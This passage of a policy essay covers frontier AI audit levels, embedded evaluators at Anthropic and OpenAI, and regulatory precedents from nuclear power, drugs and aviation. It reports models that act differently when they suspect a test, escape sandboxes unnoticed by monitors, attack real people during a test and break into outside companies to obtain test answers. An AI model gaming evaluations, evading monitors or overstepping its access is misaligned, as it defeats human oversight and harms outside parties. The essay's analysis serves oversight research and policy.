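| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
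| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | Every model's internal workings, all relevant staff and decisions, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
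| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At level 2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. Level 4 is meant to provide the confidence that rival countries would want before relying on a treaty.

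Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began soon, but they were very unsure.

Level 2 is a reasonable minimum, but it probably wouldn't catch a company like the implant maker PIP, whose staff hid the evidence before each visit, because the auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. Level 3 drops most of that assumption and also requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

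The lack of tested methods is a bigger obstacle than cost to going further. Several million dollars a year is very little for a developer in the FRONTIER Act's strictest tier.

An accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company. Staff may be using a more powerful model than the public one, with access to more tools and fewer restrictions. The developer may relax a filter soon after the auditor leaves, or protect its public product well but neglect the security of its training computers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

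### Models that suspect a test

Outside testing is also becoming less effective because models increasingly suspect they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96 percent of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The figure comes from a Chinese news account of AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

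The model was right to suspect a test, because it was in one. The 96 percent figure doesn't mean that suspicion made the model behave better, or that the model was planning anything. It would be a problem if a model were less suspicious during real work and behaved differently there.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10 percent of the time otherwise. If it is suspicious in 96 percent of tests but only 5 percent of real tasks, it will misbehave in 0.4 percent of tests and 9.5 percent of real tasks, or about 24 times as often in real use. If it is equally suspicious in both, the two rates will be the same and the test will be accurate. An evaluator needs to know how the model thinks and behaves in real use to tell which case applies.

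In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, AISI researchers Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. They also examined how readily the models could tell a test from real use.

Anthropic's own measure uses tools that read a model's internal workings. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The criticism is fair because without that estimate nobody knows how far to discount a good result. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be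 in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The three figures don't all measure the same thing, so they don't form a trend.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave badly. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulations. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A bad test result is now stronger evidence than a clean one, and the researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even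 when the model thinks the setting is fake.

Monitoring a model while it works is getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

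Reading a model's written reasoning helps less if the model can solve problems without writing it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

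Outsiders should rely less on staged tests and more on records of what models do outside tests. Developers alone hold most of those records. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have shown that they can share some sensitive material. All four gave METR access to their best internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

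The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Each operating site normally has at least two, and sites with several reactors can have more. Federal rules require the owner to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", as long as they follow the plant's security and radiation rules. The owner must also provide a rent-free office. The owner's staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

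Resident inspectors usually begin the day by checking the control room and reading about problems workers have reported since the day before. They attend the plant's planning meeting, then watch work such as a repair or a pump test. They concentrate on equipment whose failure would most increase the risk of an accident. If something serious happens at night, they go to the plant. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit to inspect areas such as fire protection. The agency publishes the inspectors' findings, usually every quarter.

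Resident inspectors spend every day with a plant's staff and may come to see things as the staff do, so the NRC normally moves them after seven years at most. It also bars them from owning shares in nuclear companies, limits their social ties with plant employees, and sends managers to check their work. The moves are hard on families, and the agency has had trouble filling the posts.

Inspectors who are at a site every day can still miss a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The damage had developed over years while resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were at the site. The owner later agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that the government could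 prove its employees had misled the NRC. The inspectors had enough access to find the corrosion, but they also needed to recognize the signs and doubt what the company told them.

### Inspectors inside AI developers

AI developers began something similar in 2026, though no law required it. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October the company gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's published conclusions.

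OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's controls.
- METR is searching OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehavior that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests capture problems such as deception.
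- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers make safety improvements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the groups credible but thinks the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. That seems right, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any requests for further access. Goodfire's work may well be valuable, but it looks more like consulting than oversight.

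| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal rules | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company |
| Scope | Anything that affects the plant's safety | Employee-like access | Agreed topics and materials |
| Who can cut the public report | The NRC, under public-records law | Anthropic, to protect confidential information | OpenAI, to protect confidential information |
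| Delay before publication | The owner can't impose one | The first report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for one |
| Who can end the arrangement | Congress or the NRC | Anthropic | The pilots end after a fixed time, and OpenAI must agree to any extension |
| Whether a regulator gets the full report | Yes, the inspectors work for one | No announced duty to send it | No announced duty; Transluce's goes to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation |

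METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows how these terms work. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29, and they interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

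Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions because readers know what kind of evidence is missing, though they still have to trust METR's reading of it.

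METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

OpenAI's terms restrict publication in other ways. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because the public has most reason to worry about agents that escape before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure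 of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a process for settling disputes, which are useful protections.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of these employees.

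Gyges is right about who holds the power, since Anthropic could send METR's staff home, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. But Gyges's conclusion goes too far, because METR found real faults and published them. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it depends less on Anthropic's money than a paid auditor would. The social ties are easier to fix. METR could adopt the NRC's methods by rotating its staff between developers, limiting their personal relationships with the people they assess, and having colleagues from elsewhere check their work.

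Staffing may be a more lasting problem. Two resident inspectors can cover a nuclear site because they have written standards to enforce and specialists to call on. METR's six people have to work out what to check as well as do the checking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

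### How to protect what inspectors see

Developers worry about three kinds of secret, and each needs different handling.

Model weights are the easiest secret to protect, because an auditor can usually run tests on the developer's computers and rarely needs a copy. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had separately probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

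A drawback of on-site work is that the company can watch the evaluator. An evaluator who uses the developer's laptops and network may reveal which tests are coming, and the developer could train its models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments that prevent leaks and stop the company from observing the evaluator. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried one with Anthropic and AISI, using protected areas of computer chips, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

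Trade secrets include training methods and how much computing power a model used. Companies considering a merger often let a "clean team" read such material while keeping it from anyone who could exploit it commercially. An auditor of AI developers could do the same by letting a few people read training records on site, under a confidentiality agreement, and pass only their conclusions to colleagues. Several developers may use the same auditor, and they will worry that it could reveal their secrets to one another.

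Some information can do harm even if no competitor sees it. A full account of how a model helped design a pathogen, for example, could help someone make one. An evaluator could publish how serious the danger is and give the method only to officials with security clearance. Governments already run classified tests on some models before release, so this wouldn't need a new kind of institution.

Drug regulation is a good model for protecting trade secrets. To get a medicine approved, a company has to tell the FDA exactly how it makes the product. Federal drug law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets they learn this way or use them for their own advantage. The Trade Secrets Act extends to all federal employees. Breaking either law can bring up to a year in prison, and anyone convicted under the Trade Secrets Act also loses their job.

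A supplier can send the FDA the recipe for an ingredient without showing it to the drug company that buys the ingredient. When the FDA reviews the finished medicine, it uses the recipe but doesn't pass it on. A firm that sells training data or computing services could give an AI regulator its records in the same way.

The limits on the FDA's secrecy are as useful as the protections. After the agency approves a new drug, it publishes its reviewers' analysis of whether the drug works and what harm it may do, but leaves out the manufacturing details. The same division would suit AI. A regulator could keep training methods secret and publish how often a model escaped from its test environment, even if the number embarrassed the developer.

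Criminal penalties don't prevent every abuse. Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, made about $3.7 million by trading shares on confidential information about drug approvals, and in 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. Secrets about AI would also attract foreign governments, which could offer more than a stock-market profit. An AI regulator should therefore log who opens each file and give most of its staff access to only part of a developer's records. Any law that relies on private verifiers should subject them to the same criminal penalties as officials.

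Government officials who leak trade secrets can go to prison, which weakens the case for keeping redacted evidence from them. Anthropic has good reason to hide research methods from its rivals, but not from these officials. The FRONTIER Act would send verifiers' reports straight to officials, and the European Commission can already demand documents. Until American law requires such disclosure, Anthropic and OpenAI could let their assessors send unredacted reports to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose federal employees the Trade Secrets Act already covers.

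Developers might still hesitate, because that law stops officials from leaking a report but not from using it against the company that supplied it. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this after the nineteen-day shutdown of its models. Congress could limit officials to using the reports for safety decisions that a company can challenge in court.

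## What made other industries accept oversight, and whether it applies to AI

AI developers could show outsiders much more without giving away their secrets, but they would need a reason to do it. Frightened customers and legislators put pressure on airlines, drug companies and nuclear utilities, and some also got something in return for accepting rules. In the long run, the government's power to keep a plane, a drug or a reactor out of use seems to have mattered most. No American statute yet gives a regulator that power over AI models.

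### From the Air Commerce Act to Three Mile Island

Aviation is unusual because its leaders asked for regulation. In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could build a plane and sell rides in it without a federal license. Crashes scared off passengers and investors, and some states had started writing their own rules. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, said aviation was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required Hoover's department to license pilots, certify aircraft and write traffic rules. It also put the department in charge of lighted airways, which airlines needed for night flights and could hardly have built on their own.

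Drug law changed only after a disaster. In the fall of 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company hadn't tested the mixture on animals, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA had grounds to seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to strengthen drug law had been stalled in Congress since 1933. In June 1938 Congress passed a version that required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

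On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were in airspace where controllers didn't keep planes apart. Congress paid for more radar and controllers, but it didn't create the agency that became the FAA until August 1958, after two more collisions that spring, each between an airliner and a military jet. Much of the resistance to creating the agency had come from inside the government, where civil and military officials competed for control of airspace.

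Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. Senator Estes Kefauver had worked for years on a drug bill that was largely about prices, but opponents had weakened it. After the Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed a stronger bill within three months. The new law made companies prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. It also ended a rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object in time.

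The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but more than 100,000 people left the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licenses for about a year and tightened its rules, while the utilities set up their own system of peer inspection. The utilities had little choice about cooperating, because every commercial reactor had needed a federal license since 1954 and they couldn't move a half-built reactor to a country with looser rules.

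### What kept companies cooperating

| Industry | No approval, no sale | Public fear | Something in return | Insurers and buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Federal certificates for aircraft and pilots since 1926 | Strong, because passengers can stay at home | Lighted airways and one national set of rules | Policies usually require a valid airworthiness certificate |
| Medicines | Proof of safety since 1938 and of effectiveness since 1962 | Weaker, because sick people still need treatment | From 1984, longer patents to make up for some time lost to testing and review | Health insurers mostly pay for approved drugs |
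| Nuclear power | Federal licenses since 1954 | Strong, especially near plants | The Price-Anderson cap on liability | The owners' mutual insurer expects them to accept peer inspection |
| Frontier AI in the United States | No statute, though officials have used export controls | Little sign that customers are leaving | Proposed: Congress would override some state laws | Many insurers are excluding AI from their policies |

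Public fear helps to pass laws, but it isn't a dependable way to enforce them because it fades. Its effects can also be hard to separate from those of other pressures. American utilities placed no new reactor orders for almost three decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but orders had already collapsed by then because of rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand. Licensing is different because a company needs the license even when nobody is paying attention.

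The Air Commerce Act of 1926 looks like the closest precedent for OpenAI's request for mandatory federal rules, but the incentives differ. Airlines wanted regulation partly because the people at risk were their own customers, who could refuse to fly. Much of the danger from AI agents falls on people who aren't OpenAI's customers, so the company isn't losing customers because rules are missing.

In these industries, insurers and buyers mostly reinforced official approval rather than replacing it. An aircraft insurer, for example, can ask for a certificate without testing the wings itself. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) expect something similar for AI, arguing that insurers can't price catastrophic risks today because they have no trusted outside assessment. Weil would have insurers do the assessing, but the history better fits Freedman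 and Hadfield's view that inspection comes first and insurance follows. Freedman and Hadfield have an interest in that conclusion, since Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, and Hadfield helped invent the idea.

Concessions can outlast the reason for them. Congress first approved the Price-Anderson cap for ten years, and the cap is now due to run until 2065. That is a reason to look carefully at the concession AI companies want.

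### Federal audits in exchange for state laws

Congress has been offering more and more in return for overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long and had four other sponsors from both parties.

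The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have had to hire a federally licensed verifier within a year of the law passing and every six months after that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the verifier would judge whether a company had followed the rules and whether its precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

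The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House went further in its March 2026 proposals, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states shouldn't regulate at all. That claim is too strong, because states regulate many companies whose products cross their borders.

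Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, makes a better argument in *Congress Should Do Something*. The Illinois act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't explicitly let any state agency write detailed rules about what that means. The federal draft would have let officials set minimum standards for audits, manage conflicts of interest and revoke licenses. It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, about ten times its recent budget. California's law shows why minimum standards matter. Bullock notes that xAI complies with it by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms.

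The federal draft would also have improved incident reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike California's, didn't require actual harm, so it was more likely to cover an agent that broke into a company's servers.

People who otherwise agreed on little opposed the draft bill. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the trade group NetChoice worried that the audits would expose trade secrets, and the conservative congressman Chip Roy called overriding state law a "non-starter". Two union presidents gave the bill a "hard no". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said it would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

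Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up state protections for nothing. Haworth is right about the ceiling, because states couldn't have added stronger rules on development. But the draft didn't give up those protections for nothing, because it required licensed audits every six months, which is much more than any state requires.

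The draft had a serious problem: it might have overridden many state laws. It defined development to include training a model and deciding whether the model is safe to release. Suppose a state requires chatbots to avoid encouraging self-harm, and a company can comply only by changing how it trains its model. A court might treat this as a rule about development, even though the state wrote it as a rule about chatbots. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does and not just how legislators worded it. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, when it struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses.

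Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden part of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, though the draft's exact reach was uncertain. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the new Illinois act, but Bullock and the Future of Privacy Forum put the act among the laws most likely to be overridden. Bullock and the Forum seem right, since the act regulates how companies develop frontier models.

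Bullock concluded that the draft was the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. A reasonable compromise would be to override only the state laws on catastrophic risk and replace them with stronger federal ones. On audits alone, the draft would have been a good trade, because if Congress had passed it in January 2027, stricter federal audits would have started by January 2028, when the Illinois ones are due to begin.

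The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan took from the larger draft in July, comes close to that compromise. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. That should leave states free to protect children from chatbots. It also seems to leave existing laws on catastrophic risk in place, though states couldn't strengthen them.

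Federal law overrides state safety rules in other dangerous industries too. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that states can't regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed those plants and could close them. The Court also ruled in 1984 that people harmed by radiation could still sue under state law, and in 2009 it allowed similar suits over a drug whose label the FDA had approved.

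The FRONTIER Act could give states a worse deal than that. Developers don't have to hire a verifier until the government has licensed one, so states could lose the power to add rules long before anyone judges whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Congress should make the override of state law start when verification does, and suspend it if verification stops. The override should also have an end date, as it did in the June draft. Companies want a federal law partly because states keep passing their own, and a permanent override would remove most of that pressure.

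The Senate is negotiating its own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on a draft that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. The draft would also let the government block some unsafe models, let companies challenge its decisions in federal court, and override state AI laws. As of September, the negotiators hadn't published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

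### Who inspects in nine other industries

The Senate's disagreement is about whether public or private inspectors should do the testing. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for a pattern in nine existing audit regimes, eight of them American and one European. They rated each regime low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on features of the risk and the audit:

- how uncertain the risks are
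- how badly outsiders could get hurt
- how much it costs to check a company's claims
- how sensitive the information is
- how far a few companies dominate the market
- how rare the auditors' skills are
- how much public attention the risks get

Public bodies were more involved where the first five ratings were high. In aviation, officials help design the checks, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private laboratories collect and judge the evidence, and officials mainly check the laboratories.

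| Audit regime | Average rating | Public audit staff for an industry with $25 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | 600–900 |
| Medical software and devices | 2.29 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | No estimate |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 250–400 |
| Cybersecurity of defense contractors | 1.86 | No estimate |
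| Credit ratings | 1.50 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.70–2.86 | Hundreds, if the risks are high |

AI's range of possible scores is so wide that it could belong near the top or bottom of the table. Stein and colleagues took their ratings for harm from Britain's National Risk Register, which didn't yet list advanced AI, so they allowed for either a low or a high score. They also allowed for AI to score low on sensitive information because few legal restrictions applied to it in 2024.

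The low scores for potential harm and sensitivity now look outdated, because AI agents have broken into outside companies and the US government runs classified tests on frontier models. Raising potential harm to medium and sensitivity to high would lift the bottom of AI's range to 2.14, above online platforms and just below medical software. This update is rough, but it makes a mainly private system harder to justify by comparison with other industries.

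Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the regimes worked. They also used crude ratings, for example judging public attention by the number of Google News results and the rarity of skills by salaries. Aviation oversight counts as heavily public, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. So the study shows how governments tend to oversee dangerous and secretive industries, but those choices may have been wrong.

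Its recommendation for AI is still sensible. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would run the tests that need deep access to a model or concern national security threats. Private auditors would check governance, most security practices and simpler tests, under public supervision. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit fits this division well. But the Act would give its adequacy review, the most sensitive and uncertain part of the work, to private verifiers chosen by the developers rather than the government.

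### Where the comparisons break down

**Agreed safety measures.** Regulators in other industries often knew what they wanted companies to do. Testing Massengill's elixir on a few animals would have revealed the poison, and the airlines of 1956 needed radar and controllers. Nobody has an equivalent test that proves a frontier model is safe, but inspectors could already check some precautions, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. Freedman and Hadfield note that Anthropic's models reached outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected one.

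**Speed of change.** Boeing still makes versions of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. That speed is a good reason to inspect a company's procedures and monitor its models continuously, but it doesn't justify exempting the company from oversight. Airlines also change their routes, crews and schedules constantly, and regulators oversee how they make those changes.

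**Number of companies.** AI is easier to oversee than most industries in this respect. A regulator could know half a dozen frontier developers very well, while the FDA has to deal with thousands of drug factories. But because there are so few developers, stopping one developer's models could disrupt a large part of the economy.

**General purpose.** A company asks the FDA to approve a drug for a particular illness, so reviewers can compare its benefits with its side effects. A language model may write poems, software and legal advice, and nobody can list all of its uses in advance. A regulator could instead test for a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and leave the model's use in hospitals and banks to the agencies that already oversee them. The difference from drugs is also smaller than it first appears, because doctors often prescribe drugs for illnesses that the FDA never considered.

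A drug company earns almost nothing from a new medicine until the FDA approves it. But an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write its code and speed up its research, so a ban on sales would take away only part of the model's value. A nuclear reactor is a better comparison because its owner needs permission to switch it on, whether or not the electricity is sold. AI law should likewise require permission before a company gives its most capable agents broad access to its own systems.

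The United States licensed civilian nuclear reactors throughout the Cold War, so competition with a rival country does not rule out oversight. American AI developers worry that strict rules would help China, and the rivalry is real, but foreign companies that want to sell AI in the United States could face the same rules, as foreign drug makers do. The government's nuclear weapons plants are a more worrying precedent. They mostly escaped outside safety regulation because of their military purpose, and contamination at the Hanford site in Washington State will take decades more to clean up. If officials come to treat AI laboratories mainly as military assets, those laboratories could escape outside inspection in the same way.

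### The argument over the nuclear comparison

People often compare AI with nuclear weapons as well as nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, private companies do much of AI development, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

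Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful. People can learn from understanding why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it and, according to one work Hatz reviews, saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead would probably face the same objection.

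Hatz also argues that nuclear history makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For a few years after 1944, influential people seriously considered giving an international body control of nuclear technology. The plans failed, so they are weak evidence that a similar plan for AI would succeed. But they show that, after a shock, governments can consider ideas they would have dismissed a few years earlier.

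Many of the critics' objections are much stronger against comparing AI with nuclear weapons than with nuclear power stations. Software is harder to track than uranium, which matters a great deal for arms control but less for an inspector who already has an office inside a known company. AI's general-purpose nature is still a problem for domestic regulators, but they can copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on access even if AI is unlike a nuclear weapon.

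### Whether the 2026 break-ins were AI's Grand Canyon

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test they were taking. One of those models was already available to the public. Anthropic then searched its records and found three intrusions by its own models, all months old. According to Freedman and Hadfield, nobody had detected these intrusions when they happened, and the models had stolen data in one and planted malware in another.

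Freedman and Hadfield say the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is true of Anthropic's cases but less so of OpenAI's. Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI might have had trouble keeping the incident quiet.

Politicians responded quickly. On September 11, Reuters reported on the Senate's plan to block unsafe models. Five days later, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced the campaign. The White House collected its six signatures at the end of the month, and European officials demanded information from developers. But Congress still hadn't passed a law by early December.

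The break-ins explain only part of this activity. Politicians had started to act because of what AI could do, before they knew that it had attacked anyone. Trahan had already agreed to the June draft, and Bullock reports that Trahan's reason was Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The export-control order that shut down Anthropic's models also came in June.

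It is too early to say whether the incidents will change the law. Congress took less than three months to act after the thalidomide story appeared, about eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths, and nearly 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. By the start of December, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

The break-ins lack some of what made the earlier events so powerful. Nobody died, and the victims were companies whose losses were hard to picture. The Three Mile Island accident didn't kill anyone either, but families fled their homes. An agent that steals data from a server doesn't give most voters a comparable reason to be afraid, though a similar attack on a hospital might.

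Legislators may not have time to write a careful bill after such an attack. In 1938 and 1962, Congress revived bills that had been under discussion for years, and the 1962 law included a requirement that had little to do with thalidomide. The FRONTIER Act could be used the same way, though its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. They should use the new version to fix its known faults, such as the computing threshold that officials can raise but not lower, because a frightened Congress may pass whatever text is ready.
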